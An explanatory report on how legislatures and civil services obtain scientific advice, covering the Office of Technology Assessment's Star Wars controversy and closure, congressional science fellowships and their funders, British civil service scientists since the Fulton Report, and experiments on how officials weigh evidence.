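Warner objects that none of the three reviewers sympathised with missile defence and that Townes had publicly opposed the programme. There are other reasons to doubt that the review was fully independent. Carter had thanked Kent, among many others, in the paper itself, and Perry was about to become chairman of OTA's advisory council, according to an OTA annual report. These ties do not make the reviewers wrong, and few people with Kent and Perry's knowledge of weapons would have had no connection with either side. But OTA chose the reviewers itself, after the paper was public,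 and their verdict persuaded hardly any of the people who had objected. A panel that included supporters of missile defence and met while Carter was still writing would have been harder to dismiss.

The advisory council told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the study. Critics said that the contract should never have gone to someone unsympathetic to the programme. They pointed out that Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme.

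The Pentagon's other complaint was about secrecy. Carter had seen classified material and visited the Livermore laboratory for a briefing on an X-ray laser. He wrote that he could describe the subject fully without secrets, because the physics was well known and the weapons existed only on paper. He and his programme manager had shown a draft to an army official, who warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other agencies, but they never obtained a formal clearance. A Pentagon inquiry found that none of the department's own people was deliberately at fault, and the FBI did not investigate.

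Carter's paper has held up well technically. The United States never built a defence that could stop a large Soviet attack. In 1988, a two-year OTA study, which had the time and outside scrutiny that Carter lacked, reached similar conclusions. It warned that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used, largely because of its software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. Carter had less support for his claim that his main judgement "appears to be the consensus among informed members" of the defence technical community. He had talked to many of them but had no panel or survey, and a Pentagon study team of specialists attacked the paper soon after it came out.

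### What Congress did about missile defence

Congress did not endorse Carter's paper or stop the programme. The paper did not prompt the full assessment of missile defence, which the board had ordered on 22 March 1984, a month before the paper appeared. When the assessment came out in 1985, Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the country could spend billions and find it had bought "greater instability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that both sides of the debate had used its analyses extensively.

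The programme inherited about $1 billion of existing work in 1984, and Congress gave it $3.5 billion for the 1987 fiscal year. That growth was large, but only about half of what the administration had wanted, Physics Today reported. The programme's director told senators in 1985 that the proposed cuts were making his scientists neglect important but unproven ideas. Spending on the beam weapons that Carter had examined rose until 1988, when it reached $827 million, and fell to $162 million by 1993, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). The original plan was to spend about $5.7 billion on them by 1990, but spending over nine years came to about $4.9 billion.

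Members of Congress had many reasons to trim the request, including the budget deficit and a treaty that banned deploying such weapons, and nobody has shown that Carter's paper changed a vote. He also had not told them to end the research. By 1988 a Pentagon panel was recommending a smaller first stage that used ground-based rockets and could be ready sooner. This was close to what Carter had said about modest goals and older technology, though the panel may have reached that view independently.

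The clearest effect was on OTA itself. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on its board, had warned in March 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by entering such partisan arguments. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut the cost of government. They could start with Congress's own spending by closing one of its agencies. The office's appropriation for 1995 was about $21 million.

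The most common argument in the debate was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, said OTA had done "a good job" and had solid professionals, but that other agencies could do the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO's auditors were not scientists and that the Congressional Research Service's researchers were busy with members' requests. Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save most of OTA by moving it into the Congressional Research Service with a third less money. The Senate's appropriations committee thought the move would substantially harm the service, and it did not happen.

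Supporters and opponents both complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports often came well after Congress had made its decisions. A Congress lasts two years, so an 18-month study could easily finish after the Congress that requested it had ended. Defenders pointed out that staff also provided briefings, testimony and short memoranda during long studies. Rush Holt, a physicist and House member, said in 2006 that many of the old reports were still useful. That is true of the polygraph report, but Walker's complaint was about whether Congress got help when it needed it.

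The office's reports were slow partly because they went through panels, reviewers and the board, which made them hard to call partisan. Carter's paper skipped most of these steps, so it reached the Senate the day before a hearing, but it damaged the office's reputation for neutrality more than almost anything else the office published.

Critics accused the office of bias both before and after the paper appeared. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so Republicans saw it as serving Democrats, however evenly the board was split between the parties. Some scholars argue that no board could have solved this, because choosing what to study and which effects to count already involves values. The board also offered less protection by 1995, when the House did not appoint its members and only the senators remained.

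The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it by funding it. The House voted to provide $6 million for this for 2020, but the final bill left the money out.

### What the Government Accountability Office does now

Congress first turned to the GAO for a technology assessment in 2001, when it provided up to $500,000 for a trial study. The GAO chose to study biometrics for border control, such as fingerprint and face recognition, and consulted 35 outside experts at meetings convened by the National Academies. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications of all kinds a year, though many were short papers.

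In 2019, at Congress's urging, the GAO set up a larger team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and a plan to reach as many as 140. It assesses technologies, gives committees technical help, audits federal science programmes and writes guides on subjects such as estimating the cost of big projects. In 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. Most of the team's members are career employees of the GAO, a much larger auditing agency, which gives them security that OTA's staff never had. If a study angered a committee, Congress would find it harder to abolish the GAO than a small office with a single purpose.

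But a team inside an auditing agency is not on hand to advise a legislator who has to vote that afternoon. A 2019 review that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Members rely on those staff to understand what the GAO sends them, and the reviewers recommended creating an office to help committees recruit science advisers. They did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had chosen not to for about 25 years.

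### Scientists on loan to congressional offices

Members of Congress can also take on a scientist as a temporary fellow, usually at no cost to their budget. Harvard's Belfer Center, which interviewed and surveyed congressional staff, scientists and lobbyists, counts temporary fellows among the sources of technical knowledge that offices use.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's biggest general scientific society, runs the oldest large fellowship programme. The programme began in 1973, the year before OTA opened, with seven fellows in Congress. By its fiftieth anniversary it had placed around 4,000 scientists and engineers across the government, most of them in executive agencies. Roughly thirty a year go to Congress. Applicants need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and several years' experience. Scientific societies such as the American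 Physical Society choose the congressional fellows and pay their stipends. The fellows then interview with members' offices and committees, and spend a year in one that both sides agree on.

TechCongress, which former congressional aide Travis Moore started in the mid-2010s, does the same for people who know computing. It does not require a doctorate, since many good security engineers do not have one. It has placed about a hundred people, and charitable foundations provide most of its money. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows who know about AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that spent mostly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

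These programmes avoid the delay that hurt OTA, because the fellow is already in the office. But nobody reviews a fellow's answers, and no bipartisan board endorses them. C. P. Snow's worry about a lone scientist among non-scientists applies to an office whose only technical person is the fellow, though a congressional fellow is junior and the member can easily ask someone else.

It is hard to tell how much fellows change, because they write private memos and draft questions that appear under a member's name, and offices that ask for a fellow probably care about technology already. To judge their effect, the programmes mostly rely on surveys and on what former fellows do next. Holt, who defended OTA, was a congressional science fellow in the early 1980s, before he ran for office. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian came to Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and stayed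 on as an adviser. In July 2017 Wyden urged the Department of Homeland Security to make federal agencies adopt a standard that blocks forged email, and in October the department ordered them to. The order seems to show Soghoian's influence, though the department had its own security experts, who may have wanted it anyway.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023, as Congress was beginning to consider laws on AI, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon into AI advisers whose salaries came, through Horizon, from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and critics told Politico that the fellows would draw legislators towards those risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also saw a commercial interest. One proposal was to license the most powerful models, which could favour companies that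 were already ahead, and Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the funder did not choose the fellows, place them or direct their work. Fellows answer to the office that hosts them, and a member who dislikes their advice can ignore it. But the critics' charge does not depend on anybody giving orders. A programme can shape advice through whom it attracts and selects, and a fellow who hopes for a career in the field may not want to disappoint the people who fund much of it. Without an example of a bill that a fellow changed to suit the donor, the critics have shown a conflict of interest but not whether it affected any decision.

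The older route had a similar problem. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Congress. Those companies had a more direct stake in AI law than a charity did. Hiring people straight from AI companies raises the same concern about conflicts of interest for governments.

Congress's ethics rules only partly address the conflicts of interest that arise when outsiders pay fellows. The Senate requires full-time fellows paid by outsiders to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Under House guidance, a fellow's duties must not benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. The House rule is easy enough to apply when the sponsor is a company with a contract at stake, but much harder when the sponsor wants a particular kind of law and would say that everyone benefits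 from it.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving as part of an effort to work with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Having more donors would make it harder to attribute a fellow's views to one family's money, but senators would also be less able to know who had funded the fellow.

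## Scientists and generalists in the British civil service since 1968

The British government employed thousands of scientists, unlike the US Congress, which borrowed them because it had few of its own. But for much of the twentieth century, most of the British government's scientists had little part in advising ministers. Departments had improvised ways of hiring scientists during the Second World War, and in 1945 the government organised those who stayed into a Scientific Civil Service with its own ranks. Generalist officials belonged to a separate Administrative Class, which kept control of policy. In 1966 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked a committee chaired by John Fulton, a university vice-chancellor, to examine the whole service. The Fulton Report came out in June 1968.

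### The Fulton committee's complaints

The committee thought the civil service still followed "the philosophy of the amateur" and too often saw the ideal administrator as a "gifted layman" who moved frequently from job to job and could take a practical view of problems in any subject. Members traced this ideal to the nineteenth century and thought it unsuited to a government with large technical projects.

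The committee also objected to the system of classes. A class was a group of staff with its own entry requirements, pay and promotion ladder, and the service had hundreds of them. Scientists had three, for scientific officers, experimental officers and their assistants. Staff found it hard to move between classes, and a scientist who reached the top of the scientific ladder was still outside the class that usually advised ministers. *The future of the Civil Service* (2013), a review of scientists' careers by the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, quotes the committee's verdict that many specialists "were not given the responsibility or authority they deserve". The committee wanted specialists to be trained in policy-making and management and given more chances to do both.

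Many departments ran two hierarchies side by side. On a construction project, engineers drew up the design while administrators of similar rank settled the policy and controlled the money. Decisions took longer because they passed between the two, and it was hard to say who was responsible for the result. Ministers usually read an administrator's account of the engineers' arguments.

### The case for the generalist

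One member of the committee, Lord Simey, dissented from its opening chapter because he thought it criticised the service unfairly. He had a good case. Few decisions that reach a minister depend on a single science. Whether to build a river wall depends on water levels, the budget, planning law and the farmers upstream, and somebody has to put all of this into one paper. Specialists may also be committed to a particular answer, whereas generalists have no theory to defend. Tizard, Blackett and Lindemann, for example, all had strong views about bombing.

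Some scientists who later became senior officials agreed with part of this. The Government Office for Science interviewed 18 senior civil servants who had a science background or worked in a scientific area. They thought it extremely valuable to understand how government makes decisions in practice, which those who had missed the training given to graduate recruits had often learned by trial and error.

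Generalists have difficulty when experts disagree, as did the judge who reviewed the bombing estimates in 1942. Generalists also tend to change posts soon after they have learned a subject. The committee wanted administrators to specialise too, either in economic and financial work or in social policy, rather than be replaced by scientists. Most members also wanted recruiters to prefer graduates with degrees relevant to government.

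### What governments carried out

Wilson accepted three of the main proposals at once. In 1968 the government set up a Civil Service Department to manage staff, and in 1970 it opened a Civil Service College to train them. From 1971 it merged the main administrative classes into one group and the scientific classes into another, and it later opened the most senior posts to people from any background. It rejected the preference for relevant degrees and never divided administrators into the two specialisms. Margaret Thatcher abolished the Civil Service Department in 1981.

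Ending the classes let scientists compete for more jobs but did not bring them much closer to ministers. In 1980 another review, by Martin Holdgate, still recommended more exchange between scientists and policymakers. After a report in 1987, the government separated a small policy core from the executive agencies that carried out its policies, and many of its scientists went to the agencies. The agencies were often outside London, while most jobs advising ministers were in Whitehall.

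In 2012 the Government Office for Science surveyed 2,172 civil servants with a background in science or engineering. About 41% felt that their wider skills were underused or undervalued, compared with 16% in a similar survey of scientists and engineers outside the civil service. Only 26% were positive about their career prospects, compared with 47% outside. However, 60% felt influential in their current job, slightly more than outside. The comparison is rough, because people chose whether to answer and more than half of the outside group were engineers. The results are nevertheless consistent with departments consulting specialists on their own subject but seldom on anything else.

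The interviews support this. Some scientists had heard that they should stop using the title "Dr" if they wanted a general policy job, and one had dropped it until getting "a proper policy job". Others had never come across this attitude or thought it was fading.

### Chief scientific advisers

Governments also recruited scientists directly into senior posts. In 1964 Solly Zuckerman, who had studied bomb damage during the Second World War, became the first chief scientific adviser to the government as a whole. By 2013 almost every department had its own adviser, normally an outside scientist or engineer on a fixed term.

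Besides advising ministers, departmental scientific advisers ask outside researchers to check their department's scientific work, and some have managerial powers. Since 2021, the Department for Transport's adviser has chaired the board that oversees research spending. The Foreign Office has put its research analysts under its adviser.

But advisers cannot make policy or oblige a minister to follow their advice, and they do not always control the research budget. They also depend on colleagues to tell them about upcoming decisions. Officials who spoke to the Government Office for Science in 2012 wanted policy teams to involve scientists earlier, since an adviser who hears about a plan after the minister announces it can do little except comment.

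The adviser at the culture department said that staff had once seen evidence as a challenge to policy, but came to see it as support after the department wrote down how it used science. The adviser considered this a success. It may mean that policy teams now ask for evidence early, when they can still use it. It may also mean that the evidence has become less awkward for the department, which would be worrying because the adviser's post exists partly to challenge it.

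### The science capability review

The culture department's document came out of a wider effort. In 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, and the Treasury published a review of how well departments could obtain and use science, with 15 recommendations. A progress update, the UK government's *A review of Government Science Capability* (2024), listed five of these as complete and ten as continuing. Its summary includes giving public laboratories a larger role in research among the five, but its detailed entries mark that recommendation as ongoing and list a forum where those laboratories can meet policymakers as the fifth completed item.

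The other four finished recommendations were mostly about paperwork and procedure. Departments had to describe their science systems, publish the research questions they wanted outsiders to help answer, and include research plans in their bids to the Treasury. The national research funder had to work out how to run joint programmes with them. The descriptions of science systems were not quite finished. By March 2023, ten departments had agreed theirs and five more were awaiting clearance.

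The unfinished recommendations were harder to carry out. The review had recommended that each department's chief scientific adviser and finance director be jointly responsible for approving science spending, but in some departments the adviser's role in spending was still unclear. Government scientists, who are expected to know the latest research, had uneven access to journals. Every department reported difficulty attracting and keeping people with important scientific skills. Slow hiring made this worse, and departments paid different rates.

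Some things had improved, including capital budgets for research outside the business department, which rose from £3.5 billion in 2021–22 to £5.8 billion for 2024–25. Officials said the review had raised the profile of science. But the Government Office for Science, which oversaw the reforms, evaluated them itself by interviewing departments and the people responsible for the recommendations. These interviewees were well placed to know what had changed but also had reasons to describe it favourably.

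### Counting scientists in the Fast Stream

The preference for relevant degrees that the government rejected after 1968 came back in a looser form in 2023, in the Fast Stream, a programme that gives graduates several postings over three to five years and prepares them for quick promotion. Early that year Simon Case, the head of the civil service, said that half of the programme's graduate recruits should come from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In October the Cabinet Office, which runs the programme, announced that it had exceeded the target. According to *Fast Stream hits 50% STEM grads recruitment target* (Markson, 2023), the target applied only to people from outside the civil service, because existing officials can join without a degree.

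This looks like a very fast change compared with earlier figures, but the government changed whom it counted. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, put the share of recruits with science or engineering degrees at 13.5% in 2016 and 19.7% in 2018. The table compares those figures with ones from the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2023* (2024) and *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025).

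| Year | Counted as scientists | Share | Recruits covered | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 168 of 1,245 | 13.5% | External | Science and engineering graduates |
| 2018 | 272 of 1,411 | 19.7% | External | Science and engineering graduates |
| 2023 | 630 of 1,084 | 58% | External and internal | Science graduates, plus anyone who met their scheme's entry rules |
| 2025 | 400 of 682 | 59% | External | Science graduates, plus anyone with a BSc or MSc |

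The 2018 percentage leaves out recruits whose degree was unknown.

The rule about entry requirements has a large effect on how many recruits to the analytical schemes count as scientists. These schemes recruit economists, statisticians, and social and operational researchers. In 2023 the Cabinet Office counted 268 of the schemes' 272 recruits as scientists. In 2017, according to the Civil Service's annual report, only 54 of 203 had science degrees. Economists who met the entry rules for their scheme counted as scientists in 2023 but would not have in 2017.

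If the analytical schemes had recruited the same proportion of science graduates in 2023 as in 2017, about 27%, they would have contributed 72 scientists instead of 268. The total would fall from 630 to about 434, or 42% of the recruits whose degrees were known. This rough correction shows that the size of the rise depends heavily on who counts as a scientist. It does not prove that the government missed its target, because the table includes internal recruits and the target did not. A minister told Parliament that the government had based its STEM count on subject groups from the Higher Education Statistics Agency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2023).

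There was probably a real rise as well. Outside the analytical schemes, the share rose from 16% in 2017 to 47% in 2023, and the government had introduced a STEM version of its generalist scheme. The looser rule may have inflated the figures for these schemes too, though probably by less. The 2025 definition is also loose, but in a different way, because British universities award BScs in subjects such as politics and management.

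The number of recruits to the specialist Science and Engineering scheme is easier to compare. Applicants need a postgraduate degree in science or engineering, or chartered professional status. The scheme grew from 18 participants in 2015 to 122 in 2022, but it remains a small part of the Fast Stream, taking 66 of the 1,084 successful applicants in 2023 and 38 of 754 in 2025. Entry fell even though the government was aiming in 2023 to increase it by 10% a year. If the aim is to recruit people for scientific jobs, this fall matters more than the overall STEM percentage.

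### How long a new intake takes to reach the top

Changes in recruitment take a long time to affect the people who advise ministers most often. Fast stream recruits are expected to move into Grade 7 jobs when they finish the scheme, according to the Institute for Government's *The size, shape and development of the fast stream*. Grade 7 is two promotions below the Senior Civil Service, which includes the heads of policy divisions.

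Suppose there are 1,000 senior posts and 20% of the people in them have science degrees. Each year 100 people, chosen at random, leave. Former Fast Stream recruits fill half of the vacancies, and people from other routes, 20% of them scientists, fill the rest. From 2023 onwards, half of each Fast Stream intake are scientists. They spend four years on the programme and need another ten to reach a senior post, so the first arrive in 2037.

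The share of scientists in senior posts stays at 20% until 2037. From that year, 25 of the 50 former Fast Stream recruits promoted each year are scientists, as are 10 of the 50 people from other routes, so scientists make up 35 of every 100 new appointments. Their share of senior posts reaches 21.5% by the end of 2037, 26% in 2041 and just under 30% in 2046, 23 years after the government met its target. It cannot pass 35% unless the other routes change as well.

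These numbers are invented, but the delay does not depend much on them. If recruits were promoted twice as fast after leaving the programme, the sequence would start five years earlier. Hiring scientists directly into senior posts works much sooner. If they made up half of all new senior appointments from the first year, the share would pass 30% in four years. This is realistic, because the Government Office for Science reported in 2013 that outside recruitment filled 39% of Senior Civil Service posts.

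### A science degree and current expertise

The Civil Service (2023) justified the target by saying that more STEM recruits would diversify its thinking on policy and help it understand science and technology. Jeremy Quin, a Cabinet Office minister, said that the government was attracting "the best scientists" to the heart of policymaking.

A science degree plausibly gives officials some useful general skills. Someone with a chemistry degree has probably handled uncertain measurements and may be quicker to notice when a briefing leaves out the conditions of a test. Scientists who answered the Government Office for Science's survey valued their ability to frame problems carefully and find the right expert. Those skills would help a generalist in almost any job. Training might also teach some of them to graduates in other subjects, and researchers have tested this in experiments with officials.

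Quin's version is harder to defend, because a degree is a poor guide to whether someone understands a fast-changing field. A computing graduate who joined the Fast Stream in September 2022 finished university before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double about ten times during a four-year graduate programme. Recruits spend those years moving between departments, often in jobs unrelated to their degree. One official told the Government Office for Science that scientific knowledge is "frozen as soon as you leave science behind".

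The STEM category is also too broad to show whether the government is recruiting the knowledge it lacks. A marine biologist and a machine learning researcher both count towards the target. In November 2023 a minister was asked how many recruits had degrees in each of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and said that the government did not collect the data in that way. The government could therefore meet the target without recruiting anyone who knew how an AI model works. When it needed such people, it created a separate body with its own approach to hiring.

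Counting economists raises another problem, because hiring more of them may be useful but does little for the chemists and engineers whom the Fulton committee thought the service had neglected. Some policy officials interviewed for the 2013 review thought economic analysis already influenced decisions more than other kinds of evidence did.

### The 2026 strategy and the quality of advice

The government's specialists now have their own profession, Government Science and Engineering, with a shared career framework and help towards professional qualifications. It published a new strategy in 2026 and has about 10,000 members, nearly three times the 3,500 it had in 2013. This growth is a poor guide to how many scientists the government employs, because people choose whether to join and membership has been open to any civil servant with a scientific background. Estimates of the number of government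 scientists and engineers in 2012 and 2013 ranged from 8,000 to 15,000, depending on the source.

The profession reports that it met 62% of the objectives in its 2021 strategy. For example, it launched an exchange programme with universities and industry, and online science lessons for other officials. Its own evaluation found gaps in support for "deep specialists", who use detailed technical knowledge most of the time. They hold 35% of the profession's jobs and are the people a department is most likely to need when a new technology appears. Only 8.3% of the jobs are in information and computing sciences, compared with 21.7% in engineering.

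The new strategy addresses some of the older complaints. It includes plans for a development scheme for deep specialists in 2026 and for trials of two programmes by 2027, one to prepare mid-career scientists for senior posts and one to recruit mid-career scientists from outside. Outside recruitment could change the senior ranks sooner than the Fast Stream can, if departments offer enough jobs and competitive pay. The profession also plans to study the careers of ten former members of its talent schemes by 2028, sixty years after the Fulton report, to find out what stops people from reaching the Senior Civil Service.

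Most of the strategy's measurable goals concern activity or satisfaction, such as the number of mentoring pairs, ratings of leadership classes and the share of members who open the newsletter. These may be reasonable goals for a professional network, but meeting them would not show whether ministers receive better advice. The 2024 review of science capability cannot show this either, because it relied on interviews and did not compare advice from before and after the reforms.

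Such a comparison would be difficult but possible. Outside scientists could read a sample of old and new briefings without knowing their dates and judge whether each described the evidence and its uncertainty correctly. Departments could also record when a chief scientific adviser first saw a proposal and whether it changed afterwards. The 2019 review asked for guidance on comparing the quality and outcomes of government research, which might have been a first step, but in January 2024 the Government Office for Science was still considering how to do it.

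## Experiments on how officials weigh evidence

The Fulton committee and its critics disagreed about whether generalists could handle technical advice, but neither side tested its view. Economists and political scientists have since run experiments on working officials and politicians, the people who receive the advice.

Some officials mishandle evidence because they can't tell a strong study from a weak one, others because nobody has told them about the relevant research, and others because they read the data to fit an answer they already prefer. Training might help the first group and a good briefing the second, but neither will necessarily help officials who have already made up their minds, who may only learn to argue better for their view.

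### Training Pakistani officials in causal inference

The most detailed test of training took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, taught officials causal inference, a set of methods for working out whether one thing caused another. The paper calls these officials deputy ministers, but they were new recruits to an elite career service, closer to Britain's Fast Stream recruits than to its ministers. They were 27 years old on average and had passed an exam that admits about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year. Their future jobs included advising cabinet ministers.

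In October 2020 each official chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how to tell cause from coincidence. Its ideal is the randomised controlled trial, in which a lottery decides who gets a programme and researchers then compare the two groups. *Mindsight* is a self-help book that does not cover evidence. The researchers used a lottery weighted towards each official's choice to assign the books. Officials who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose *Mindsight* had an 85% chance of getting that. The researchers could therefore compare officials who wanted *Mastering 'Metrics* and got it with those who wanted it and did not.

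Everyone in both groups wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and a second essay on how they would use it in their job. In March 2021 they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it online, and the best essays won gift vouchers. The course counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, which affect an official's postings. Of the 213 officials in the intake, 190 took part.

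| Measure | When | Self-help group | Effect of econometrics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative analysis, out of 5 | March 2021, before the lecture | 2.7 | +0.9 |
| Importance of quantitative analysis, out of 5 | March 2021, after the lecture | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Would run a randomised trial before launching a policy | March 2021, after the lecture | 40% | +22 percentage points |
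| Research methods exam | 4 to 6 months after the training | – | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Public policy exam | 4 to 6 months after the training | – | +0.5 standard deviations |
| Teamwork exam | 4 to 6 months after the training | – | None |

In May 2021 the researchers asked the officials to choose between computer labs and a deworming campaign for the schools of Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. The two options cost about the same, and other officials of their rank were facing the same choice at the time. The instructions recommended the computer labs, so anyone trying to please the researchers would have chosen those. On average, both groups expected deworming to raise children's later earnings by about 5%. They then read a short summary of a 20-year randomised study that had found a rise of 13%.

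The self-help group's beliefs hardly moved, and some who had guessed too low lowered their guess further. The officials trained in econometrics moved their guesses towards 13%, and the share of them choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The increase came from people whose first guess had been below 13%. This makes sense, because those who had guessed higher had no new reason from the study to favour deworming.

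The training also raised the amount of public money officials said they would pay for the results of a randomised trial by about 300%, and lowered the amount for correlational data by about a third. The correlational data compared schools that happened to have a deworming programme with schools that did not. The training did not change what officials said they would pay for a senior official's advice.

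In a presentation of the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported how the officials acted in their jobs a year after the training. Those who had studied econometrics were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy that had trial evidence, and they recommended three times as much money. The training had no effect on their recommendations for repairs to schools and orphanages, which had no such evidence. This is the trial's most important result because it concerns real budgets.

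### How far to trust the Pakistani results

The change in attitudes may have faded faster than the paper implies. Its abstract reports a 50% rise in the rating of quantitative analysis six months after the training, but the officials gave those ratings at the end of the March workshop, just after a lecture on the subject. The survey before the lecture better measures what they had retained, and it found a rise of about a third, four months after they received the books. Only the funding recommendations were made as much as a year later.

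The exam results are promising but imprecise because so few officials took part. The true effect on the public policy exam could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.8 standard deviations. The research methods exam covered hypothesis testing and regression, which the book also covers, so part of the gain on that exam comes from having already studied the material.

Researchers often register a trial publicly before it starts, listing the outcomes they will compare, so that they cannot later pick whichever ones showed an effect. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered this one in December 2022, more than two years after the officials had chosen their books. The funding results may be sound, but they lack that protection.

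Choosing deworming also does not prove good judgement, because the benefit depends on how many local children have worms, and the summary gave no figure for Kuchlak. It gave no margin of error either. The trial shows that training made officials more responsive to one kind of evidence, which is a narrower skill than weighing evidence well.

The course was cheap and mostly online. It worked about as well for officials with low scores in the mathematics entrance exam as for those with high ones, though 190 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. A government that wants this skill could probably teach it to the generalists it already has, whether or not it sets a target for recruiting science graduates, as Britain has for the Fast Stream.

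Mehmood and colleagues have repeated the course with 230 tax officers, again with a comparison group. Half also received a summary of an experiment showing that reminder letters raise tax payments, and the other half received a correlational study with the same conclusion. This design can show whether trained officials distinguish strong studies from weak ones. As of January 2023, the team had collected the data but not finished the analysis.

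### Shorter courses

Two hours of training can also have some effect. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) describes a trial with 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, who signed up for a course without knowing which of two they would get. One course, based on material from the European Commission's research centre, taught them how to find and judge evidence, and the other covered organising citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved the politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it.

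*Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a trial of an online behavioural economics course for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean, found larger gains, but they are weaker evidence of how officials make decisions. Officials who took a seven-question test after the course scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than those who took it beforehand. People usually do better on a test straight after a course on its subject, and seven questions cannot show what they will do at work a year later.

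*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise or correlational findings, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did, and the more professionalised politicians were no better at telling the two apart. An adviser who reports a large effect is therefore likely to be believed even if the evidence is weak, which is a reason to state the quality of the evidence in the same sentence as the result.

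### Telling leaders about research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after reading them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average they did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

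In another experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazilian municipalities. The mayors heard a presentation on reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple policy that research had shown to work, and received a printed brief. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. The two figures imply that the session raised use of the letters from about 30% of municipalities to about 40%.

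This is a large effect for one meeting, and it shows that some good policies go unused because leaders have never heard of them. But reminder letters are an especially easy policy to adopt, because they are cheap, they bring in money and a mayor can order them. The Pakistani officials without econometrics training received good information in a few lines of text and ignored it. Perhaps the Brazilian mayors responded because someone explained the research to them in person, or because they wanted the revenue.

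How far research spreads within an organization can also depend on who receives it. In *How Do Organizations Learn?*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026) sent World Bank staff research on the effects of generative AI. They varied whether senior or junior staff received it, what recipients believed about their colleagues' use of AI, and how credible the research seemed. The trial's registration, *AI at the World Bank* (2023), covers 511 divisions. Findings spread significantly further when senior staff received them, as measured by how many colleagues looked at the material and remembered its details. The signals about credibility and colleagues' use of AI had no detectable effect.

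This is a problem for governments that hire young technical specialists and place them several layers below the minister, because the specialists may know the most but be badly placed to spread it. The obvious remedy is to brief the division head along with the specialist. However, the experiment measured attention and memory, not whether anyone made a different decision.

### Good news and margins of error

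Officials who read research can still draw too much from it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, comparing policymakers with researchers and with practitioners who work on development programmes. The policymakers expected better results from the programmes than the other groups did and were more certain of their predictions, although they said they knew the programmes less well. Participants who saw the results of evaluations changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also took little notice of confidence intervals, which are ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

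Ignoring a study's confidence interval is a serious mistake, because the interval helps determine how far the study should change someone's mind. Suppose an official expects deworming to raise earnings by 5%, with a margin (here, a standard deviation or standard error) of 5 points, and a study then finds 13%. The usual statistical rule is to average the two figures, weighting each by one divided by the square of its margin. If the study's margin is 2.5 points, it gets four times the weight of the official's guess, and the new estimate should be 11.4%. If the margin is 10 points, the study gets a quarter of the weight of the guess, and the estimate should be 6.6%. Without a margin for the study, nobody can say whether the Pakistani officials who moved towards 13% went too far.

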